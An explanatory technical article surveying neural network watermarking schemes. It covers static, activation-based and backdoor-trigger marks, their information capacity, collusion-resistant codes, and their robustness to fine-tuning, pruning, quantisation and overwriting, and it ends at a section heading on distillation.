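In the DICTION paper's tests, a 256-bit message had little effect on the ordinary task. The digit classifier was 98.54% accurate without a mark and 98.61% accurate with DICTION. A classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs was 86.81% accurate without a mark, 86.62% with DICTION and 86.02% with the paper's version of DeepSigns.

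An owner who draws a matrix at random can expect random bits from any unmarked network, because the matrix is independent of that network. The trained projection P, by contrast, is fitted to return b for one network and something else for another. Its loss includes no independently trained third network, so training does not guarantee random bits from one. An owner would have to test P on such networks before treating a match as evidence.

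### Why an ordinary query is not enough

An activation mark counts as dynamic because the bits read from it depend on the input. If pictures of sevens produce average activations of (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) in the three-unit layer above, the projections become −0.65 and 0.7, and the same matrix gives 01 instead of 10, although no weight has changed.

A service that returns only predictions does not reveal these activations, although Rouhani and colleagues describe the owner as collecting them by querying a remote service. If the owner sends one of the secret zeros to an online service that runs a stolen copy, the service answers "0", as would any competent digit classifier. Countless different lists of 512 activations lead to that answer, so it reveals almost nothing about the average.

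In *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!*, Aramoon, Chen and Qu (2021) present GradSigns, which puts the owner's signature into the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient describes how the loss changes when a pixel changes slightly. It isn't part of the network's output, but someone can estimate it from outside by sending slightly altered pictures and comparing the probabilities that come back. Aramoon and colleagues report that owners can verify the signature through a prediction service, and they tested the scheme on networks for small photographs, house numbers and faces.

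### Backdoors as watermarks

Most marks that an owner can read from outside the network use the predicted label. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) based such a mark on backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone who controls the training teaches a network to give wrong answers to particular inputs and leaves its other answers alone. An owner can do the same, keep the inputs secret, and later recognise the network by its wrong answers to them.

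Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images and assigned each one a class at random, such as "automobile". They then trained the network on these images in the same way as on any other labelled images. Each update of the weights used a batch of 100 ordinary images plus two abstract ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each abstract image appeared about ten times in a full pass through the data, or about 600 times in 60 passes. They also tried adding four and eight abstract images per batch, but two worked best.

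The owner can include the triggers from the start or train a finished network further with them. Both methods worked:

| Task | Mark | Accuracy on test images | Triggers with the owner's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | None | 93.42% | 7% |
| | From scratch | 93.81% | 100% |
| | Added afterwards | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | None | 74.01% | 1% |
| | From scratch | 73.67% | 100% |
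| | Added afterwards | 73.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | None | 66.64% | 0% |
| | From scratch | 66.51% | 100% |

The mark never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 the marked networks were slightly more accurate than the unmarked one. An abstract image has no correct class, so learning an arbitrary label for it doesn't contradict what the network learns from photographs. The network only needs enough spare capacity to memorise labels for 100 extra images.

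The output version of DeepSigns also uses random images with random labels, but selects them more strictly. The owner looks for images whose activations fall in regions that few training images reach. Rouhani and colleagues start with 20 times as many candidates as they need, so 400 for a set of 20, and fine-tune the network on them at a tenth of the usual learning rate. They then choose the triggers from the candidates to which only the marked network gives the assigned label, because an input that the unmarked network already labels that way wouldn't help tell the two apart.

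### Patterns, signatures and adversarial examples

An owner can also make triggers out of ordinary pictures. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2018), the owner places a visible pattern on some training images and changes their labels. Li, Wang and Barni reproduce an example in which a marked network labels a picture of a car "automobile" with a probability of 0.99996, but labels the same picture "airplane" with a probability that rounds to 1 when the pattern is added. The network has learned to respond to the pattern, so the owner should be able to make more triggers by placing it on other pictures. Zhang and colleagues also tried using images unrelated to the task and pictures with added noise as triggers.

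Guo and Potkonjak (2018), in *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks for Embedded Systems*, made the pattern invisible. The owner turns a picture x into a trigger by computing

x′ = x + αm

where m is a signature derived from a pseudorandom sequence of bits and placed at random pixel positions. The strength α has to be small enough for people not to notice the change but large enough for the network to learn it. Guo and Potkonjak find it with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values. They first train the network on unsigned pictures, then fine-tune it to give the signed ones their new labels.

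An unmarked network should label a picture the same way with or without such a signature. In the results that Li, Wang and Barni reproduce, an unmarked digit classifier gave the owner's label to 0.10% of the signed pictures, and the marked classifier gave it to 98.38%. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 98.99% to 98.48%.

Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, keep the correct labels and choose pictures that are hard to classify because they lie close to the decision boundary, where the network's answer switches from one class to another. Ordinary training images cannot identify a particular network, because any good classifier labels them correctly. Forcing wrong labels onto arbitrary pictures would identify the network, but Le Merrer and colleagues think it would noticeably harm accuracy.

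They produce these pictures with a standard method for making adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the loss and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each pixel value changes by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. A picture that the network now misclassifies is a "true adversary". One that it still classifies correctly is a "false adversary", which has moved closer to the decision boundary without crossing it. The trigger set contains equal numbers of each.

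The owner then fine-tunes the network until it classifies all the true and false adversaries correctly. In one example, the original network classified an altered 2 as a 9, and the fine-tuned network must classify it as a 2. Fine-tuning shifts the decision boundary slightly to put the true adversaries on the correct side, while the false adversaries keep it from moving too far elsewhere. Le Merrer and colleagues compare this to stitching the boundary around the points.

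Adi and colleagues gave 100 pictures random labels without visibly damaging the network, which weakens the case against arbitrary pictures. However, their pictures were abstract, while Le Merrer and colleagues had in mind inputs that the network must also handle in normal use.

Inputs near the decision boundary can also be used for fingerprinting. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the owner records the existing network's outputs for such inputs and checks whether other networks give the same outputs. Le Merrer and colleagues' scheme is a watermark because it fine-tunes the network.

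### Entangled and non-entangled triggers

Entangled triggers, such as secret training images, signed photographs and slightly altered digits, resemble the inputs the network is meant to handle. Non-entangled triggers are inputs the network would not receive in normal use, such as pure noise, or an abstract image given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. A photograph with a visible pattern is closer to the entangled kind, although the pattern is unrelated to the task.

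Li, Wang and Barni expect a trade-off between entangled and non-entangled triggers. Entangled triggers make the network use the same internal features for the task and the mark, so trying to remove the mark is likely to damage performance on the task as well. But entangled triggers also affect accuracy more, because the mark competes with the task for those features. With non-entangled triggers, the network can learn separate features for the mark, which should protect accuracy but make the mark easier to remove by fine-tuning.

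The accuracy figures reproduced from Zhang and colleagues do not show this difference. On CIFAR-10, the unmarked network was 78.6% accurate. The network marked with a pattern on ordinary pictures reached 78.41%, and the one marked with unrelated images reached 78.12%, so the non-entangled triggers did slightly worse. On handwritten digits, both marked networks were more accurate than the unmarked one. Gaps this small could easily arise by chance in a test of 10,000 images.

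Bellafqira and Coatrieux argue that the DeepSigns watermark is fragile because its triggers resemble ordinary images. Further training on a class pulls the activations of its triggers back towards those of the other images, which erases the message. Noise triggers do not resemble the training images in this way.

The two arguments concern different marks. DeepSigns requires the network to produce particular activations for a secret picture of a zero while still classifying it as a zero, so ordinary training on zeros works against the mark. In a scheme with signed pictures, the signature separates the triggers from the rest of their class. Ordinary training contains no signed pictures, so it doesn't directly teach the network to ignore the signature. Whether entanglement helps therefore depends on what the owner trains the network to do with the trigger.

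### How many matches are enough?

A marked network may lose some of its prearranged answers when someone modifies it, and an unmarked network will give a few of them by luck. The owner therefore needs a threshold. The usual way to set one is to assume that an unmarked network gives the owner's label to each trigger with probability p, independently of the others. The number of matches among n triggers then follows a binomial distribution:

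P(k or more matches) = Σ_(i=k)^n C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of n.

With 100 triggers, ten classes and random labels, p is 0.1. An unmarked network should match about 10 triggers, with a standard deviation of 3, so the 7 matches that Adi and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10 are unremarkable. The chance of 20 or more matches is about 1 in 500, and the chance of 30 or more is about 2.4 in 100 million. An owner who sets the threshold at 30 can still recognise a copy that has lost 70 of its 100 prearranged answers.

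A smaller set gives weaker evidence. With 20 triggers and ten classes, Rouhani and colleagues count a network as a copy if it matches on at least eight triggers. By the same formula, an unmarked network would do so about 4 times in 10,000. They tested six unmarked networks, three with the same structure as the marked one and three with different structures, and had no false alarms. Six networks are far too few to check a probability that small. Nobody could train enough networks to check 2.4 in 100 million, so that figure has to come from the assumptions.

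The value of p depends on the type of trigger:

| Trigger | Label the owner wants | How often an unmarked network gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract image (Adi and colleagues) | Random class | About 1 in 10 with ten classes |
| Picture with a visible pattern (Zhang and colleagues) | A class other than the true one | Rarely, if the network ignores the pattern |
| Picture with an invisible signature (Guo and Potkonjak) | Prearranged class | 0.1% or less in the results above |
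| Picture near the boundary (Le Merrer and colleagues) | True class | Assumed to be 1 in 2 |

Independence is the less safe assumption. In their formal analysis, Adi and colleagues assume that a network assigns random labels to inputs with no correct class, but real networks usually give similar pictures the same label. If the 100 triggers consist of ten groups, each containing ten near-identical pictures with the same label, an unmarked network will tend to match a whole group or none of it. Three matching groups are then enough for 30 matches. The chance of that is about 7%, compared with 2.4 in 100 million if the matches were independent.

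Drawing a separate random label for every trigger solves this problem. An unmarked network might label every abstract image "bird". Its answers would be perfectly correlated, but it would match only the triggers that were assigned the label "bird", and each trigger had a 1 in 10 chance of that. Whatever the network answers, the matches are independent because the labels were drawn independently. The calculation is therefore sound for the labels Adi and colleagues used, provided the owner drew them at random and the suspect network had no connection with them. An owner who picks triggers or labels after seeing the suspect network's answers can produce any number of matches.

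Choosing labels at random does not prevent false matches if every trigger has the same pattern and the same new class. If that class is airplane, for example, an unmarked network that happens to associate the pattern with airplanes may match nearly all the triggers, so a hundred triggers can provide little more evidence than one.

Triggers near the decision boundary have a similar weakness, because an unmarked network can work out their labels from the pictures. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unmarked network has an even chance of classifying each one correctly. With 100 triggers, they report a copy if the network makes fewer than 42 errors. Even if the assumption holds exactly, this test would wrongly report about 4% of unmarked networks as copies.

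The risk of falsely accusing an honest network depends on how often adversarial examples made for one network also fool another. Half of the 100 triggers are false adversaries, which the original network classified correctly before fine-tuning. If an honest network also gets those 50 right, it has to misclassify at least 42 of the 50 true adversaries to avoid an accusation. Le Merrer and colleagues expect few false alarms because adversarial examples tend to fool networks other than the one they were made for. Rouhani and colleagues consider such examples too unstable to rely on for this and expect many false alarms. They add that different networks trained for the same task often have highly correlated decision boundaries, so one network's successes on these triggers are unlikely to be independent. An owner who uses this kind of trigger should measure the error rate on a range of unmarked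 networks instead of assuming it is one half.

### Networks that mark every picture they produce

A classifier needs triggers because each ordinary answer is one of a few labels, and changing the label to hide a signal would make the answer wrong. If a network generates images, its owner can mark every output by having the network slightly alter thousands of pixels without anyone noticing, so no triggers are needed.

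Li, Wang and Barni describe a scheme for networks that remove rain from photographs or bones from chest X-rays. It adds several parts to the network being protected:

- An embedding network takes each finished picture and hides the mark in it.
- A discriminator tries to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, and the embedding network learns to make this impossible.
- An extraction network learns to recover the mark from marked pictures and to return an empty result for all others.

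The marked pictures stayed close to the unmarked ones. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image similarity, was 39.98 decibels for the photographs and 47.89 for the X-rays. These values mean that pixels typically differed by about 1% and 0.4% of the full brightness range.

An imitation trained on marked pictures learns to add the mark too. It may distort the mark, so the owner trains an imitation in advance and includes the pictures it produces when training the extraction network. In the experiments, the mark recovered from an imitation's pictures had a correlation of nearly 1 with the original.

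A separate network adds the mark, so a thief who copies only the rain-removing network gets an unmarked one. Li, Wang and Barni also mention a scheme by Wu and colleagues in which the image network's own weights produce both the picture and the mark hidden in it, so a thief cannot simply leave out the part that adds the mark.

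## How much information can each kind carry?

Static marks have carried the longest messages in published tests. In such a test, researchers lengthen the message until some bits come out wrong. Li, Tondi and Barni did this with the CIFAR-10 network that Uchida and colleagues had used, in three layers whose filter averages form lists of 576, 1,152 and 2,304 numbers:

| Averaged weights | Message length | Bits wrong, threshold at zero | Bits wrong, dither modulation |
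|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1,024 | 0% | 0% |
| 576 | 1,200 | 15.67% | 0% |
| 1,152 | 2,048 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,152 | 2,400 | 12.46% | 0% |
| 2,304 | 4,096 | 0% | 0% |
| 2,304 | 4,800 | 11.88% | 0% |

Li, Wang and Barni credit Uchida and colleagues with demonstrating the 4,096 bits, but the longest message Uchida's team tested was 2,048 bits. The error-free readings in the threshold column also depend on a steeper sigmoid, which Li, Tondi and Barni chose. With the original sigmoid, about 75 bits (7.32%) of a 1,024-bit message in the smallest layer were wrong. In the survey's results, dither modulation also reached a limit in the smallest layer, where it misread 5% of a 2,048-bit message.

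### More bits than weights

Each bit of the message fixes only the sign of a projection. Uchida and colleagues advised keeping the message shorter than the list of averages, because otherwise the problem becomes overdetermined. That would be true if each bit fixed the projection's exact value, since 1,024 equations in 576 unknowns generally have no solution.

For example, two weights can be plotted as a point in a plane. Each row of the secret matrix defines a line through the origin, and the row's bit depends on which side of the line the point lies. Three lines cut the plane into six sectors, each giving a different message, so two weights can carry only six of the eight three-bit messages. Four lines make eight sectors, so two weights can carry only eight of the 16 four-bit messages.

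Thomas Cover proved a general version of this for perceptrons in 1965. The share of T-bit messages that M weights can carry equals the chance of getting fewer than M heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At T = 2M this is exactly one half. With hundreds of weights, the share drops steeply around that point. For example, 576 weights can carry more than 99.9% of 1,024-bit messages but only about 8% of 1,200-bit messages. The threshold column of the table fits this limit of about two bits per weight.

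Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them, because the same weights must also classify photographs. In a network for traffic signs, which also had 576 averages, the threshold rule misread 13.09% of the bits in a 1,024-bit message. Margins also shrink as the message gets longer. In Uchida and colleagues' smallest layer, the watermark loss rose from 0.0008 at 512 bits to 0.067 at 1,024.

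Cover's limit does not apply to dither modulation, because dither modulation allows many separate intervals for each bit. Li, Tondi and Barni used all three layers at once to write 8,400 bits, and read them back without error. The marked network misclassified 8.19% of the test images, compared with 8.73% for the unmarked one.

All these payloads are tiny compared with the storage space in the weights. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* cites earlier experiments (2025) in which 19 to 27 of the 32 bits that store each weight could be overwritten without harming the network. The 576 averages come from 36,864 weights, which could hold about 700,000 bits at 19 bits each. But the overwritable bits are the least significant ones in each weight. Saving the network at lower precision discards many of them, and any further training changes them.

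### Activations and output labels

Rouhani and colleagues' measurements do not show that activations have a higher capacity than static marks, although they criticised static marks for their bounded capacity and expected activations to be more flexible. Their scheme, DeepSigns, carried up to 64 bits in the digit classifier and up to 128 in each of two CIFAR-10 networks. Longer messages increased reading errors and reduced accuracy. The survey by Li, Wang and Barni gives these limits in its text, but its table lists payloads of 4, 4 and 128 bits, the lengths Rouhani and colleagues used when they measured accuracy.

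The marked layer of the digit classifier has 512 activations, so DeepSigns used eight for each bit. DICTION later wrote 256 bits into a digit classifier's activations, so the limit on capacity comes from the DeepSigns scheme and not from activations in general.

Rouhani and colleagues also wrote that the output layer could hold only a one-bit watermark. A year later, the same three researchers showed otherwise. Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar (2019), in *BlackMarks*, read messages of 20, 30 and 50 bits from predicted labels alone. The owner proceeds as follows:

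1. Average the network's output values for each class, and let a clustering program sort the classes into two groups. One group stands for 0 and the other for 1.
2. For each 0 in the message, take a picture from a class in the 0 group and alter it until the network assigns it to a class in the 1 group. For each 1, do the reverse.
3. Fine-tune the network to give the altered pictures their original classes, with an extra penalty for any answer in the wrong group.
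4. Start with ten times as many pictures as needed. Keep only those that the marked network classifies as intended and that four unmarked networks get wrong.

To read the message, the owner submits the pictures in order and notes which group each answer belongs to. The 50-bit mark barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.44% to 99.42% on handwritten digits, from 92.09% to 92.19% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.39% to 56.36% on ImageNet.

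However, the desired answer to each picture is its true class, which an unrelated network may also give. When Chen and colleagues queried six unmarked networks for each task, one ImageNet network got 49 of the 50 bits right. If its answers had been independent of the message, it would have got about 25. The filter in step 4 did not prevent this, perhaps because the four unmarked networks it used were the owner's original and three fine-tuned versions of it. A 50-bit message of this kind can be read, but a near-perfect match is much weaker evidence than it would be if the bits were independent.

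### Three bits in a label

Random labels on abstract images avoid this problem, because the images don't indicate which labels they have. Each label can also carry more than one bit. In *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) number the classes of an eight-class network from 000 to 111 and read three bits from every answer, so a message of L bits needs L/3 triggers.

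Most output marks are zero-bit by design. Adi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on 100 random labels drawn from ten classes. If they had used only eight classes, 100 labels could have encoded a 300-bit message. They didn't need to read a message, because they already knew the labels and only had to count the matches.

The number of triggers an owner needs depends on how many classes the network has. Reading 1,024 bits takes 1,024 triggers with two classes, 342 with eight or ten, and 114 with 1,000, where each label can hold nine bits. The network has to memorise every trigger, and the owner has to send each one to the suspect service.

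Li, Zhao and colleagues estimate the loss of accuracy for triggers that look like ordinary training images. They treat each trigger as one mislabelled training example, so the loss is

F(L) = L / (D log₂ B)

for D training images and B classes. At three bits per trigger, 1,800 bits take 600 triggers, or 1.2% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The formula therefore predicts a loss of roughly one percentage point. In their experiments, a message of this length in ordinary-looking triggers cost only 0.16 points. A likely reason is that the network can memorise a wrong label for one picture without misclassifying similar ones.

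Ordinary answers have no such spare capacity. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) explains why for watermarks meant to pass from a network to an imitation trained on its answers. If a service returns only labels, the correct labels use the channel's whole capacity, so any watermark information has to replace some of them. DAWN does this by falsifying a few of its answers.

### Capacity after an attack

A payload measured on an untouched network is of limited use to an owner whose network has been stolen and altered. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore define capacity as the information that can still be read after the most damaging change that costs at most a given loss of accuracy, δ:

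C(δ, L) = min_θ max_p(m) I(m; m̂)

L is the length of the message, m is the message written, and m̂ is the message read. θ is the change to the weights, which may lower accuracy by at most δ. I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which reading m̂ reduces the owner's uncertainty about m. The maximum is over all choices of p(m), the probability that the owner uses message m.

Nobody can try every possible change, so they derive a bound from the bit error rate. Suppose that an attack flips each bit with probability e, independently of the others. Before the reading, a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has one bit of uncertainty. Afterwards, the owner still doesn't know whether the attack flipped it, which leaves an uncertainty of

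H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Each bit read therefore provides 1 − H(e) bits of information, and the whole message provides

C ≤ L(1 − H(e))

With 256 bits and an error rate of 10%, H(0.1) is 0.469, so the capacity is at most 256 × 0.531, or about 136 bits. About 230 of the 256 bits are correct, but the owner doesn't know which ones, so an error-correcting code has to use about 120 of the 256 bits to find and repair the errors. At an error rate of 50%, the capacity is zero, because each bit is as likely to be wrong as right.

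Li, Zhao and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound in all cases and as exact when the bits are independent. The bound can fail when errors occur together. If an attack flips both bits of a two-bit message half the time and neither bit the rest of the time, each bit is wrong with probability 0.5, so the formula gives a capacity of zero. But the owner can always tell whether the two bits were equal, which is one bit of information.

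### Six schemes compared

To estimate capacity, Li, Zhao and colleagues altered a marked network in steps, recording its accuracy and the message's bit error rate after each one. They used fine-tuning, pruning and an attack they call adversarial overwriting, in which a thief who has the owner's secret key and a tenth of the training data trains the network to carry a random message instead of the original. Overwriting removed the most information for a given loss of accuracy, so it gave the lowest estimates of capacity.

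Researchers marked an image classifier for CIFAR-10 with six schemes. Two store the message in the weights. A third, MTLSign, uses a small added classifier to read each bit from the hidden activations for one trigger. The other three read three bits from the predicted label for each trigger. The owner's identity is 1,024 bits long, a size taken from a digital signature standard, and the owner adds redundant bits to protect it.

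The table shows how long the coded message has to be for the identity to remain readable in every altered copy whose accuracy is within one or three percentage points of the unmarked network's:

| Scheme | Read from | Length for 1 point | Accuracy cost, in points | Length for 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida's threshold | Weights | 1,600 | 0.30 | 3,600 |
| Dither modulation | Weights | 3,900 | 0.38 | 8,192 or more |
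| MTLSign | Activations | 1,300 | 0.16 | 1,900 |
| Triggers with a visible pattern | Labels | 1,500 | 0.13 | 4,100 |
| Ordinary images as triggers | Labels | 1,800 | 0.16 | 5,000 |
| Triggers near the decision boundary | Labels | 1,450 | 0.12 | 2,800 |

The accuracy losses are for the lengths in the third column. By the formula above, a 1,600-bit message can still carry 1,024 bits of information when about 7% of its bits are wrong.

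Dither modulation held the longest messages in untouched networks, but it needs by far the most redundancy in this comparison because its intervals are narrow. The label schemes perform about as well as Uchida's and reduce accuracy less. The payloads measured in untouched networks agree with the usual view, repeated by Choi and colleagues, that white-box watermarks have a larger capacity, but the results of this comparison do not. The order might change with a weaker attacker, since most thieves would not have the owner's key.

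### Reading the message many times

A thief who wants to keep the network accurate has a reason to stop altering it as soon as the mark becomes unreadable. The stolen copy may then be only slightly past that point, and many networks close to it may still give the right message. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore read the mark 100 times under slightly different conditions and take a majority vote on each bit.

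With white-box access, the owner can add a little random noise to the weights before each reading. A black-box service does not allow this, so the owner varies the triggers instead. Li, Zhao and colleagues train a generator on 10,000 examples to produce variations of the key that affect the reading as noise in the weights would.

Voting shortened the required message for every scheme. For a tolerance of three points, Uchida's scheme needed 1,800 bits instead of 3,600, and triggers with a visible pattern needed 2,500 instead of 4,100. Training the network to tolerate variations in the key often shortened the message further, but it also lowered accuracy, so the paper recommends voting without the extra training.

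They describe the method as going beyond the capacity of the watermark, but it goes beyond only the capacity of a single reading. Their definition of capacity depends on how the owner reads the mark, and a vote over 100 readings is a better way to read it. For a black-box mark, this requires 100 times as many queries, so a 1,024-bit message at three bits per label would take 34,200 queries.

### Tracing a leaked copy

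Few owners need thousands of bits to embed a name in a network. Twenty bits can distinguish more than a million customers. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) uses only ten, enough to distinguish 1,024 copies. Each bit has its own trigger, and the owner reads the bit by checking whether that trigger produces its prearranged output. For language models, *SEAL* (2025) uses 64 bits by default and was tested with 32 to 1,024.

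Longer messages become useful when customers cooperate by averaging the weights of their copies, which weakens each customer's mark. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2018) addressed this with a variant of Uchida's scheme. The simplest version gives each customer a separate direction in the space of projections. It needs as many dimensions as customers, and averaging ten copies reduces each customer's signal to about a tenth.

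Their better version uses anti-collusion codes, which make it possible to tell from the pooled copy who took part. The codes come from a balanced incomplete block design, a way of choosing groups of k positions out of v so that every pair of positions occurs together in exactly one group. Each customer gets one group, and their code has a 0 at the positions in that group and a 1 everywhere else.

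With v = 7 and k = 3 there are seven groups: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. The customer with group 123 has the code 0001111, and the customer with group 145 has 0110011. If these two average their copies, the signal stays at full strength only where both codes have a 1. An owner who reads a 1 only at full strength therefore gets 0000011 from the pooled copy.

The last two positions rule out every customer whose code has a 0 in either of them, leaving only groups 123 and 145. Any other pair of customers would leave a different pattern, so the owner can identify both members of any pair.

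Such a code with v bits serves (v² − v)/(k² − k) customers and identifies groups of up to k − 1 colluders. With 31 bits, an owner can serve 155 customers and identify up to two colluders (k = 3), or serve 31 customers and identify up to five (k = 6). Chen and colleagues tested the code for 31 customers and identified every colluder in groups of up to five.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* applies the idea to language models in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The owner trains a set of small weight changes once and adds a different combination to each customer's copy. A set of 64 changes, four options for each of 16 positions, gives 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations, or 32 bits.

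The owner can read the same codeword statically, from the added weights, or dynamically, from the router's choices or the output probabilities after a secret trigger. Attribution was up to 100% accurate with white-box access and at least 98.8% accurate from the outputs. To identify customers who average their copies, the owner assigns codewords from a Tardos code, a randomised anti-collusion code. The largest group the owner can trace depends on codeword length and the number of customers, so the owner cannot hand out all 4.3 billion possible codewords and still expect to trace averaged copies.

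## Which watermarks survive further training, compression and copying?

A thief wants an altered copy of the network to keep working, so a test of robustness needs to measure both how much of the watermark remains and how well the network still does its task. A watermark is robust enough if it disappears only when the network becomes useless.

A static watermark survives changes to the network as long as its projections stay on the correct side of their thresholds. A dynamic watermark depends on the network's response to a trigger, so every weight between the trigger and the response can matter, but no single weight has to keep its value as long as the response stays the same.

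### Fine-tuning

The fine-tuning loss does not depend on the owner's secret matrix. The weights therefore move mostly in directions nearly orthogonal to the matrix's rows, and their projections onto those rows change only slightly.

Uchida and colleagues tested whether a 256-bit watermark survives further training by retraining marked networks without the watermark term, and no bit changed. For a network trained twice on CIFAR-10, the watermark loss rose from 0.00048 to 0.00087, which corresponds to a fall in the typical projection from about 7.6 to 7.1. Another network was trained first on Caltech-101, a set of pictures of 101 kinds of object, and then on CIFAR-10. Its typical projection started lower and fell further, from about 5.1 to 4.2, but it also kept every bit. The survey by Li, Wang and Barni likewise gives zero errors after 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

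Fine-tuning data contains no triggers, but fine-tuning can still change how a network labels them, because the same weights process both triggers and ordinary pictures. After Adi and colleagues retrained marked networks on STL-10, another collection of photographs, the networks still gave the owner's label to 72% and 62% of the triggers, down from 100% but far above chance.

Later tests were less favourable to triggers. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, combined further training with a penalty that moves the weights far from the settings that carried the mark. Training without the penalty then restores accuracy. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, credit this kind of attack with removing marks that their inventors had called resistant,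 without reducing accuracy. But they had difficulty reproducing the full effect, and Shafieinejad and colleagues had released no code that could explain the difference. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) compared eleven schemes in *SoK* and also found that the method often weakened a mark without removing it, though it did remove Adi and colleagues' mark from networks for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

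Ordinary fine-tuning can remove a watermark. Bansal and colleagues watermarked a CIFAR-10 network using trigger images with text printed across them, as Zhang and colleagues had done. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning, the network gave the owner's label to only 17% of the triggers. But in an evaluation by MPAI, a standards body for AI-based data coding, two networks still gave the owner's label to all of their triggers after ten epochs.

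The two tests differ in more than length. Bansal and colleagues gave the thief as many labelled pictures as the owner had, none of which the network had seen before. MPAI resumed the original training, and the networks' error on their ordinary task did not change, so their weights had probably barely moved. The number of epochs is therefore a poor measure of how severe a fine-tuning test was, and the distance the weights moved is a better one.

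### Pruning and lower precision

In Uchida's scheme, each weight contributes to the projections in proportion to its size, so the small weights that pruning removes affect the watermark least. Uchida and colleagues removed the smallest 65% of the weights in the marked layer without causing any bit errors, and at 80%, two of the 256 bits were wrong. Removing weights at random or starting with the largest raised the watermark loss faster. For comparison, they cite compression work that removed between 16% and 65% of the weights in the convolutional layers of one well-known network and between 42% and 78% in another.

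Quantisation rounds the weights so that each takes up fewer bits. If the program rounds to multiples of q, the error in each weight has a standard deviation of q/√12. Averaging over 64 filters divides this by 8, and adding up 576 averages with random multipliers of typical size 1 multiplies it by 24. If the rounding errors are independent, a projection therefore changes by about

(q/√12) × 24/8 ≈ 0.87q

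With 16 levels between −0.5 and 0.5, q is about 0.07 and the projection moves by about 0.06, which is negligible compared with a margin of 7. The dither modulation of Li, Tondi and Barni is more vulnerable because its margin is at most 0.16 in their main setting.

MPAI measured both changes on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet8. It marked them once with Uchida's scheme and once with unrelated images as triggers:

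| Change | Network | Static mark: bits wrong | Rise in task error | Triggers matched | Rise in task error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits per weight | VGG16 | 0% | 9.4% | 99% | 10% |
| | ResNet8 | 0% | 13% | 54% | 39% |
| 2 bits per weight | VGG16 | 0% | 765% | 12% | 683% |
| | ResNet8 | 0% | 345% | 12% | 249% |
| Half the weights pruned | VGG16 | 0% | 10.9% | 93% | 15% |
| | ResNet8 | 0% | 73% | 30% | 161% |
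| 90% of weights pruned | VGG16 | 0% | 763% | 14% | 682% |
| | ResNet8 | 0% | 372% | 10% | 273% |

The rises appear to be relative to the original error rate, since accuracy could not fall by more than 100%. A rise of 763% would take an error rate of about 10% to about 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. The two columns of MPAI's pruning results for triggers on VGG16 seem to be swapped, so they are switched back in the table above.

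The static mark remained perfectly readable even in networks that performed no better than chance. The owner reads it from sums over one layer, which do not depend on whether the rest of the network still works. Trigger responses require a working network, so they fail when the network can no longer perform its task.

That advantage has little practical value, because nobody can profit from a network that only guesses. Both marks survived when compression barely affected performance on the task. The difference matters between these extremes, when compression damages the network but doesn't reduce it to guessing. With half its weights pruned, ResNet8 matched only 30% of its triggers, below the 40% that MPAI requires for detection, although MPAI describes the mark as recovered. At that level of pruning, the network made more than twice as many mistakes as before.

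The static mark was also cheaper to add. Training took about 17% longer with it and about 63% longer with triggers.

### A second mark over the first

Someone who knows which scheme the owner used can write another mark into the same network. With Uchida's scheme, this means training the same averaged weights to fit a second, independent random matrix. The new matrix's rows overlap slightly with the old ones, so moving the weights along the new rows disturbs the old projections.

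Uchida and colleagues wrote a second 256-bit message over the first in three layers of different sizes:

| Averages in the layer | Share of dimensions that 256 new rows span | Bits of the first message read wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 576 | 44% | 30.9% |
| 1,152 | 22% | 8.6% |
| 2,304 | 11% | 0.4% |

The middle column may explain why the smallest layer was affected most. In the largest layer, most of each old row lies in directions that the second message does not use, so the second message probably interferes with it less.

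At an error rate of 30.9%, a plain reading no longer gives the full message, but the owner could still recognise the network. They would still read about 177 of the 256 bits correctly, and an unmarked network would match that many less than once in a billion tests. By the capacity formula in the previous section, about 28 bits of information remain. A more determined attacker can do greater damage. Bansal and colleagues cite Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), who found Uchida's mark easy to overwrite.

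A second set of triggers need not conflict with the first, because the two sets use different inputs. The main risk is that the extra training changes the network's answers to the first set. MPAI planned overwriting tests for both schemes in its table but published results only for a third scheme, No-Constraint Traceability, which stores values at secret positions in the weights. A second mark damages this kind of watermark only where it replaces the same weights.

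### Why distillation loses the mark

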